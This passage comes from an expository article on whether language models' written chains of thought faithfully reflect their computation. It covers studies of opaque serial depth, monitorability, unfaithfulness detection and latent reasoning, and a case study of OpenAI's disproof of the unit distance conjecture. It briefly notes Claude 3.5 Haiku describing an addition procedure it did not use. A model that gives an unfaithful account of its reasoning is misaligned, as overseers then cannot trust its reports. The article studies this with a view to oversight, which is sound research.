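5. Train the earlier version on examples selected with that direction. Keep the direction only if these examples help more on new theorems than an equal number of random ones, with the automatic inequality tactics unavailable.
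6. Randomly divide 120 graduate students into two groups. One studies the selected examples and the other studies random examples from the same fields, all in ordinary notation.
7. Give every student 12 new states and ask for the next step. People who don't know the student's group translate each step into Lean. The step counts as correct if the prover can complete a proof from it within a fixed budget that was too small without it.

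The experiment would succeed if the first group got at least 10 percentage points more steps right than the second and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero. The grandmaster study had no such comparison group. The standard error would be about 3.7 points, assuming success rates around 40 per cent and twice the usual variance because answers from one person are related. If the earlier version of the prover improved but the students did not, the direction might represent a skill specific to Lean.

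This design leaves out the novelty filter, so it would test whether a concept is teachable, not whether it is new. To look for new definitions, researchers could collect the objects that the prover names repeatedly in unrelated proofs, add the most common ones to its library, and see whether it then finds shorter proofs of unseen theorems. Mathematicians would still have to judge the results. Asvin G. argues that a concept creates more mathematics by opening new questions than by shortening old answers, and proof length does not measure whether a concept opens new questions.

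## Reading the written reasoning instead of the circuits

People who want to know how a language model solved a problem can also read what it wrote while working. This requires no probes or patching, and it is often the only option. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers published in May, that the companies behind many leading models do not share weights or activations.

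The guide defines externalized reasoning as producing explicit intermediate steps, in a form others can inspect, on the way to a final answer. The steps may be sentences, equations, programs or a log of the tools used. The words "on the way" matter because a model can also write out steps that played no part in reaching its answer.

### Three kinds of text

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. These lines are part of the computation if the model has to read back 340 and 68 to add them, but if it had already computed 408, they are a justification written afterwards. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 was a justification of this kind.

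A finished proof is meant to convince a reader that its conclusion is true. Its author may have found the steps in another order or guessed the result first, but that doesn't make the proof worse.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning to compute an answer by altering a step. If they change 68 to 58 and let the model continue, it should answer 398 if it relies on that line and 408 if it doesn't. Nwadike and colleagues recommend tests like this for faithfulness. However, a model that corrects the error will also answer 408, even if it was relying on the text.

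A proof only has to be valid, meaning that each step is correct and the steps fit together. A chain of thought can faithfully report the model's reasoning and still be invalid, if the model relied on a mistaken step. Haiku's account of addition was valid, but it didn't describe the method the model had used.

The same model's written steps can help produce its answer in some cases and merely justify it in others. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) inserted flawed steps halfway through chains of thought in which Qwen 3-4B judged whether requests to a music assistant were safe. In "hard" cases, defined as those in which inserted errors damaged performance, the insertion shifted the model's activations along a safety direction for many steps afterwards. In "easy" cases, the effect soon faded. That definition makes the difference less surprising,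 but the result fits a plausible expectation that, in mathematics, a model depends less on written steps when it can solve the problem without them.

### What a reader has to assume

Reading can replace the study of circuits only if all of the following are true.

1. Long mathematical arguments have to pass through the text.
2. The words mean roughly the same to the model as they do to a mathematician.
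3. The text doesn't omit or misstate the causes that matter.
4. The model doesn't keep the real solution in its hidden states.
5. Future models continue to reason in text.

Mathematics is a good subject for reading a model's written reasoning because readers can check the steps themselves. Someone who only wants a new idea can use a valid step from an unfaithful chain of thought. But faithfulness matters to people who want to know how the model reasons.

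### Why long problems need written steps

A transformer does a limited amount of sequential work for each token. What a late layer computes can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this by opaque serial depth, the largest number of operations a model can perform in sequence, each depending on the one before, between two points people can read. Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n. If each neuron in a layer multiplies four inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function, the layer has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Extra neurons don't increase this depth, because they work in parallel.

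For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate the upper bound

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, the bound is 11,662. Doubling the amount of text it reads adds only 20 operations. But if the model writes 10,000 tokens, each can depend on the one before, and the bound on the whole sequence rises above 100 million.

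Nwadike and colleagues argue that reasoning needs this room because it is a kind of search, in which the next step and the stopping point depend on the results so far. One example is repeatedly applying the rule that halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Reaching 1 takes 16 steps from 7 and 111 steps from 27, and nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the number of steps. A model that writes down each result can continue as long as needed, while a single pass through the layers stops at a fixed depth. In theory, an idealised transformer that writes t tokens can simulate any computation of t steps.

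The argument still allows a model to do a lot of work without writing it down. More than 11,000 operations could cover a lot of mathematics, and nobody knows how many sequential steps a particular proof requires. Claude Opus 4.5 evaluated a three-operation expression without writing down any of the steps. A model can also recall a result it saw in training, which takes very little depth. So the argument supports the claim that a long, unfamiliar calculation must leave something in the text, but it doesn't show that every important idea will appear there.

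### Whether the words keep their meaning

The model may use the text differently from how a reader understands it, and the bound on depth does not rule this out. *State over Tokens* (2025) compares written tokens to the state of a running program, which holds what the next step needs rather than a log of earlier steps. Different computations can lead to the same state. A mathematician may likewise depend completely on a margin note, such as "use Tuesday's trick", that nobody else can understand.

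The main reason to expect words in a chain of thought to have their ordinary meanings comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who argue that predicting human text teaches a model to use words much as people do. But later training rewards text that leads to correct answers, whether or not people can follow it. The researchers believe this later training has so far shaped chains of thought less than the original training on human text, but that this could change if companies scale up the later training.

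Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out conditions for counting tokens as a readable point:

- the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand
- developers have not added outputs without such an origin
- developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data

A company can check these conditions before it trains a model. But the measure is designed to exclude the effects of ordinary later training, so text can meet all the conditions and still be hard to follow.

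In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in its newest model. Sheffield and colleagues quote the company's chief scientist as saying that the computation depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, a large increase in depth can't explain the decline.

Mathematical words may be safer to take at face value than most, since using them wrongly soon leads to invalid steps. If a model draws correct conclusions from "compact" in case after case, including unfamiliar ones, it is using the word much as a mathematician does. A reader of the proof doesn't need the model's internal representation to resemble a textbook definition, and correct use wouldn't show that it does.

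### Causes that the text leaves out or gets wrong

Nwadike and colleagues review earlier studies in which models sometimes justified an answer without mentioning the cue in the prompt that influenced it. In other experiments, researchers shortened chains of thought or inserted errors into them, and the answers often stayed the same.

The guide responds that a report can be incomplete without being false. Many tests count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it omits a cue that affected the answer, but a cause of the answer need not be part of the reasoning for it. An unmentioned hint can also influence the answer through the written steps, by changing which steps the model takes. A mathematician's notes may leave out the conversation that suggested a method and still accurately record how she used it. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve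 it, rather than give up on written reasoning because its faithfulness is imperfect.

This seems right about omissions, but it doesn't cover misstatements such as Haiku's description of a procedure it had not used. Sometimes the omitted cause is also what the reader wants to know. A chain of thought might begin with "try a compactness argument" and proceed faithfully from there without showing what led the model to that approach.

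#### Comparing sentences with circuits

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading chains of thought with a four-step method that checks the text against the network. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of problems, including algebra word problems from the AQuA collection.

1. It selects a few tokens in each sentence where the model is uncertain and where a different token would change what follows.
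2. It traces a small circuit for those tokens.
3. It builds one graph of the whole chain from the circuits and another from the model's hidden states as it processes the sentences.
4. It measures the distance between the two graphs and labels the chain unfaithful if the distance is large.

The system was trained on chains of reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. On the algebra problems, its judgements matched the labels 77 or 78 per cent of the time (two tables in the paper differ). A language model that judged only the written reasoning matched them 73.7 per cent of the time, so the circuits added about four points. Systems trained on logic, factual questions or biology mostly transferred poorly to algebra, and vice versa.

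The comparison is somewhat indirect because both graphs come from the model's internals and don't represent what the sentences mean to a reader. People assigned the labels by applying set criteria to observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the system learned to reproduce their judgements. The experiment therefore can't show how often those judgements are wrong about the computation.

#### Patching a whole chain of thought

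Written steps could also change the model's computation without describing it accurately. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested whether the activations behind written steps affect the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 simple word problems. Each prompt had two versions, one beginning with a worked example and the other with an example that gave only the answer.

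Ordinary activation patching intervenes at one position, but a chain of thought covers many. So the team copied each attention head's output at each token of the written solution into the answer-only run, just before that run gave its answer. Copying one head at a time had little effect. They then grouped the tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and copied the outputs of all the selected heads together. This shifted the answer-only run's predictions substantially towards those of the run with written steps. Activations from a different problem reproduced the shift more weakly, and random activations did not reproduce it.

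The team also switched off the selected heads. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model solved in each condition, including a third in which it saw only the equation.

| Heads switched off | Written steps | Answer only | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen by patching | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen using random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

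The drop from 21 to 0 shows that the selected heads matter, but heads chosen for their response to random activations were almost as important. Some of the damage also had little to do with reasoning. Without the selected heads, the model sometimes confused the worked example with the real problem or left out the phrase that introduces the answer. Dura and colleagues therefore describe a set of overlapping components that support reasoning, and say that the text may be only partly faithful.

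### Solutions in the hidden states

A model might work out a solution in its activations but fail to write it down. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tests this on 1,319 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The researchers took the hidden state of a single token in a written chain of thought, inserted it at the end of a prompt asking for only the answer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half the layers.

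| Problems solved | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Written steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one insertion succeeded | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's written reasoning failed on about 200 problems. For all but six of them, some hidden state from the failed attempt led to the right answer.

The last row depends heavily on the number of attempts. A chain of 150 tokens in Llama's 32 layers allows about 2,400 insertions, and only one has to succeed. On average, between 18 and 33 per cent of insertions in Llama succeeded, depending on the layer. When the team replaced the hidden states in the successful insertions with random vectors of the same size, 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer. The content of the state therefore matters in most of the successful cases, but some need only a disturbance.

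The hidden states may not have contained finished solutions either. After an insertion, the model could write several hundred tokens, and it often began working through the problem in steps. When Llama wrote out a full solution, it was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent when it went straight to a number. Hidden states from the first quarter of the chain worked best, although the model had usually done little of the arithmetic by then. When the model had enough room to write, it recovered 80 per cent of the problems from the best single location in that quarter, and no more than 24 per cent from any location later in the chain.

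Many of these insertions may simply have switched the model back to reasoning in writing. A comparison with random vectors can't rule this out, but inserting hidden states from a different problem could help. If those worked nearly as well, the gain would come from a change in how the model works through the problem, not from a solution contained in the hidden states. Mehrafarin and colleagues do show that a failed chain of thought can leave useful information unused. But the model used that information best when it could write more text, which favours reading the text.

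### Reasoning that never becomes text

In latent reasoning, a model feeds vectors back into itself in place of written words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied this in small transformers that had to carry out a sequence of calculations modulo m:

s₁ = x₁, then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod m)

With m = 50 and the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the results are 3, 13 and 16 (66 modulo 50). The models learned to solve such problems both by writing out every result and by using six latent vectors. Training encouraged the models' internal states just before the answer to be similar with either method.

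On problems with three inputs, the researchers could read the middle result, 13 in this example, from the latent vectors. They also replaced the activations at the start of the latent steps with those from a problem with the same last input but a different middle result. The model then gave the other problem's answer 90 per cent of the time. So on these short problems, the model was computing in steps without writing them down.

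With four inputs, the researchers could usually find both intermediate results. On longer problems they found only the last one or two, and giving the model up to 20 latent vectors didn't reliably produce a fuller sequence of intermediate results. They found none on longer problems with a prime modulus.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much information the model has to retain. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the model no longer needs to store which it had. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any number other than zero is reversible, so earlier inputs still matter. The table gives accuracy on sequences of up to 32 inputs for some of the moduli they tried.

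| Modulus | Written steps | Latent steps | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 49 | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

The result for 49 fits the explanation well. Although 49 isn't prime, only 6 of the 48 possible multipliers lose information, and latent reasoning did almost as badly as with the primes. The low score for written steps modulo 43 is harder to explain. The researchers found the same general pattern in a second task without modular arithmetic, where they could directly control how many steps lost information.

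Mathematical proofs probably contain both kinds of step. Later steps can often use a lemma without the details of how it was proved, but the last page may depend on an assumption from the first line. This evidence suggests that latent reasoning would work least well on arguments that keep returning to early details. However, the models were small, with at most seven layers, and used one particular method of latent reasoning, so this is weak evidence that large models will need to keep writing out their reasoning.

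Sheffield and colleagues report that opaque serial depth has grown only slowly in open-weight models in recent years. They warn that some newer designs could increase it greatly because they carry unreadable vectors forward through the whole text.

Whether a design has this problem can depend on what people can read. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by revising a draft over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque serial depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are readable. If they aren't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which is usually 12 to 16.

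### Which level answers which question

A model's written reasoning shows which concepts it invokes and what it uses them for, while circuits show how it carries out a single step. For example, if a model uses compactness to prove that there is a largest triangle with its corners on a given circle, a reader can see this in the argument and check that the model applies compactness correctly.

The reader can't see how the model recognised that the space of possible triangles is compact. It may have applied the definition, used the rule about closed and bounded sets, or remembered a similar exercise. All three could produce the same sentence, so researchers would need to test the model on unfamiliar cases and intervene on its activations as it writes the word "compact" to tell them apart. Even a complete account of that step would not explain why the proof needs compactness, which the text already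 makes clear.

The same division applies to arithmetic. If a solution includes the line 226 − 68 = 158, the surrounding text explains why the model subtracts. Finding out whether the model used heuristics or a general procedure to get 158 requires studying its neurons.

Written reasoning can also make circuits easier to study, since most circuit methods explain one token at a time. A chain of thought divides a proof into many single-token choices and gives analysts a hypothesis about each one, so they can focus on the few where an important concept enters. They could then use the circuit to check the text. For example, if changing the model's representation of compactness where the concept enters the proof left the rest of the argument unaffected, the model probably relied little on the sentence about compactness.

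How a model chooses an idea is harder to study, both in the written reasoning and in the circuits. A model may decide to use compactness in the single pass before it first writes the word, so the text will contain the choice but perhaps not the reason for it. Readouts of unwritten words, such as those from the J-space, might show which other ideas were active at that moment. Researchers would still need to change the problem one detail at a time to find out which detail prompted the choice.

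## What the written record showed in one research result

After its model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI published an edited account of the reasoning behind the proof. Readers can look for the point where the model chose its idea and see how much the account reveals about that choice.

The conjecture concerns the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If we place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid and got

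n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that this extra term must shrink to zero for every arrangement of points. The best ceiling anyone has proved, from 1984, is much higher, at roughly n^(4/3).

OpenAI (2026) announced that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, showed that it can be about 0.014. If we take the constant c in Erdős's formula to be log 2 and ignore smaller terms, the new formula exceeds his only when n has roughly 10^21 digits, which is far more points than anyone could draw. But the conjecture is about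 growth rates, so any fixed positive δ refutes it.

### From a grid to a tower of fields

Erdős's construction relies on numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting changes of sign and order, a grid has 16 steps of length √65. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, every point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance 1. The prime factors of 65 are 5 and 13, and multiplying by another suitable prime, 17, doubles the number of steps to 32. But longer steps need a larger grid, and the suitable primes keep getting bigger, so each doubling requires enlarging the grid by a larger factor than the last.

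We can also describe these steps with complex numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Among these numbers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, whose distance from zero is exactly 1. Each suitable prime has two mirror-image factors, and choosing different combinations of factors across the primes gives different directions.

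One prime can split into many more factors in a number field of higher degree. *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, a blog post on the result, roughly estimates that t primes might split into Dt factors in a field of degree D, forming Dt/2 mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(Dt/2) combinations. We can therefore get more combinations by keeping the same primes and increasing the degree of the field, instead of adding ever larger primes.

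*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that turns this idea into points on a plane in three steps.

1. They take fields of growing degree from a class field tower, in which a chosen prime splits completely at every level.
2. They turn combinations of factors into numbers of absolute value 1. A combination is an ideal, a stand-in for a number that restores unique factorisation, and it may not correspond to an actual number. But the class number limits how many types of ideal there are, so many combinations must share a type, and their ratios do give numbers.
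3. They treat each number in the field as a list of f complex coordinates. They collect numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed bound and plot one coordinate of each.

Adding one of the numbers from the second step moves a plotted point by exactly 1. It also changes each hidden coordinate by exactly 1, so most points stay within the bound. If there are at most B^f points, and the number of pairs per point is at least A^f for some fixed A above 1, then

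pairs ≥ n × A^f ≥ n^(1 + log A/log B)

The extra exponent, log A/log B, no longer shrinks as n grows. This requires the class number to be smaller than the number of combinations. An infinite class field tower has a bounded root discriminant, which keeps the class number below a fixed number raised to the power f.

The tower must also stay infinite when the chosen prime has to split at every level. In one example from Alon and colleagues, the prime is 101, and only the odd primes from 3 to 17 may have repeated factors in the tower's real fields. The tower's symmetries then form a group with five generators and at most six relations, which are equations that the generators satisfy. By a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, such a group is infinite if the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. That limit is 6.25 for five generators, so the tower is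 infinite.

### What people simplified

The model's proof used many split primes at once and chose one of only two options for each pair of factors. It therefore needed enough split primes for the number of combinations to outgrow the class number, without letting the root discriminant grow too large. After reading the proof, Sawin realised that a simpler proof needs only one prime if it allows high powers of that prime's factors, because each pair then offers many options instead of two.

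Alon and colleagues also point out that mathematicians already knew how to build towers in which infinitely many primes split, so the model's balancing was unnecessary. Victor Wang, who co-wrote the companion paper, suggested replacing the model's towers of cubic fields with simpler towers based on square roots. The resulting proof takes a few pages for readers who know graduate-level number theory, but its explicit exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10^−38.

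Sawin reached 1.014 by sharpening every step. For example, he used a smaller relative of the class number and let primes split less completely, which makes the tower easier to build. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues later used similar techniques on another open Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture. People could therefore extend the idea using the proof and a good knowledge of number theory, without access to the model's activations.

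### What OpenAI released

The public record has three main parts:

- the proof, which the model generated in one attempt and people then edited for clarity with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- an abridged and rewritten version of the model's chain of thought
- the companion paper by nine mathematicians, with the simplified proof and their individual reflections

OpenAI did not release the model's original output, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The model is internal, so outsiders can't run it or study its activations. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or given a special procedure for searching through proofs. The company tested it on a collection of Erdős problems, including this one.

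That selection matters when we interpret the chain of thought. Melanie Matchett Wood notes in the companion paper that the result doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed proofs. A model that looks for counterexamples to many conjectures will sometimes try a false one, and without seeing its failed attempts, we can't tell whether it had a particular reason to doubt this conjecture.

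### The route in the rewritten reasoning

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* begins with constructions that fail. One construction takes d unit steps in unrelated directions and includes every possible sum of them. This gives 2^d points, each with d neighbours, so the number of unit-distance pairs grows only like n log n. Another uses the powers of (3 + 4i)/5, but this is Erdős's grid in another form. In the text, the general problem is to fit many unit steps into a system with few independent directions.

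Number fields come up after an argument about coordinates. Any finite arrangement of points can be replaced by one with the same unit distances whose coordinates are algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients). The fields containing those coordinates might have enormous degree. In the text, this first looks like an obstacle to proving the conjecture, but is then suggested as "a source of possible counterexamples".

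The central idea appears by the ninth page, in a passage about a tower with bounded root discriminant in which a fixed prime splits completely. The text then mentions that the hidden coordinates might cancel the gain. No ready-made theorem turns up, and the text moves on. Many pages then cover a different source of unit steps, with the recurring problem that those steps may be too large in the hidden coordinates.

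A clear explanation of how to choose the primes appears much later, on pages 56 and 57. If we choose small primes first and then look for a field in which they split, the field's discriminant becomes too large. If we choose the field first, the primes that split in it may be huge, but they stay the same as the tower grows. These primes make δ tiny but not zero, which is enough.

Readers would want this kind of explanation from written reasoning because it identifies a mistake in the earlier plan and explains why reversing the order fixes it.

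The editing makes it harder to tell how the model found the idea. The text reopens some questions it had apparently settled, and we can't tell whether the model did the same or the rewriting changed the order. Alon and colleagues' quotation of the passage about enormous degree matches the rewritten text, so at least some of their remarks may be based on it.

Even experts found no clear reason in the text for the model's choice of cubic towers, beyond a line suggesting that "nuisances" in the simpler towers would disappear. The rewritten reasoning discusses the simpler towers, so the model had evidently considered them.

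### How much was already in the literature

Most of the parts of the argument already existed. Golod and Shafarevich had proved their theorem decades earlier, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split in infinite towers. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about combinations that share an ideal class. Others had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. The phrase "Hajir–Maire-type constructions" appears in the rewritten reasoning, so the model was drawing on at least some of this work.

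The new step was to let the degree of the field grow in a problem about the plane. Sawin explains in the companion paper that number theorists had little reason to try this. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid takes larger and larger numbers from a single field, and it gives essentially the same bound for every field, so nothing suggested that a sequence of fields would help.

Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from varying fields of bounded degree. He also considered letting the degree increase, but found it daunting because so many quantities change at once. Human mathematicians could therefore have taken this step, though none had completed it.

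Arul Shankar credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if they'd had a reason to look. These views are compatible, because a combination of known methods can be original, and deciding that it is worth weeks of work can be the hardest part.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Here the hints might include "look for a counterexample" and, at Sawin's suggestion, "try fields of increasing degree but keep the primes small". Gowers suspects the full series would be fairly short, but he warns that a lot of additional thought could lie behind each written step.

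### What a formal check settles

Two Lean formalizations of the disproof are 14,831 and roughly 33,000 lines long. Both assume two earlier theorems. A reader who accepts those theorems and the formal definitions no longer has to worry about a gap in a long calculation.

The check doesn't show that the assumptions are true or that the formal theorem says what mathematicians meant. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, explain that no program can check with certainty whether the formal theorem matches the original statement, because the original is in ordinary language. Their system, Theo, uses language models to translate papers into Lean. They applied it to seven papers, including two OpenAI manuscripts, and asked human experts to review the results.

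Theo also tests each new definition by trying to prove familiar facts about it. If someone defined compactness wrongly, Theo might fail to prove that a continuous function on a compact space has a maximum. But some wrong definitions can still pass these tests. The system also found a gap in one published proof, which shows the value of checking every step.

A formal proof is also a poor record of discovery because it omits abandoned routes and doesn't indicate which step was surprising. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* presents the disproof as a problem to formalize and divides its outline into arithmetic and geometry. The outline makes the argument easier to follow, but someone had to supply it. Lean would accept a formalization of either the model's cubic towers or the simpler ones, but mathematicians learn more easily from the simpler version.

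### What circuits could add

We already know from the proof why class field towers produce many unit distances, so finding a circuit in the model would add little to our understanding of the geometry. It could help explain why the model spent so long searching for a counterexample and why it turned to number fields.

Shankar offers several explanations for the search for a counterexample, including good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a general preference for constructions. Researchers could begin to separate these without examining the network's internals. They could give the model a mix of true and false conjectures, disguised so that it can't recall the answers, and compare how often it looks for counterexamples to each kind. A general preference for constructions would lead it to look about equally often for both, while good intuition would lead it to look more often when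 the conjecture is false.

Someone with access to the original reasoning could run a similar test on the model's turn to number fields. They could change the passage about enormous degree, let the model continue many times, and count how often it still turns to number fields. If it did so about as often as with the original passage, that passage probably wasn't the cause.

Activations would be useful if the idea was present before the model wrote it down. A good comparison would keep the question about n points but change how we measure distance. As OpenAI notes, mathematicians have proved that most non-Euclidean distances obey Erdős's conjecture in a certain sense. Ordinary distance is special because its square is a complex number multiplied by its conjugate, which makes the number-field construction work. Researchers could look for a feature that represents number fields and is active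 only when the problem uses ordinary distance, then transfer it between the two versions.

If this feature responded to that multiplicative structure, that would be evidence that the model recognised why number fields were relevant. If it were equally active for both distances, the model might just try number fields on many geometry problems. Only OpenAI could run these tests, and it wouldn't need to find a full circuit for class field towers to do so.

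### Concepts that nobody has formed

Every important concept in this proof came from people. The model combined number fields, ideals and class field towers in a new way, and number theorists could follow the argument because they already knew these concepts. The proof is good evidence that written reasoning can convey a new combination of ideas, but it doesn't test whether a model can convey a concept that no human has formed.

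The 722 preprints that OpenAI published in October 2026 are an obvious place to look for such a concept, but no published assessment appears to have identified one in them or measured how readable they are as a group. Most attention has gone to whether the results are correct, which is understandable after the early withdrawals.

Wang writes in the companion paper that verification of the unit distance proof went smoothly partly because the final argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Nine mathematicians simplified the proof, which was a few pages long, and traced its sources. Giving the same attention to hundreds of manuscripts, or to a proof as long as the 1,147-page one that OpenAI has withheld, would be much harder.

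A new concept would be easiest to find if the model had defined it, since readers could then search the preprints for recurring definitions, as they might with a prover. If the model instead kept repeating a construction without naming it, mathematicians could still notice the repetition in the text, and researchers with access to the activations could test whether the model was treating those constructions as instances of the same idea.
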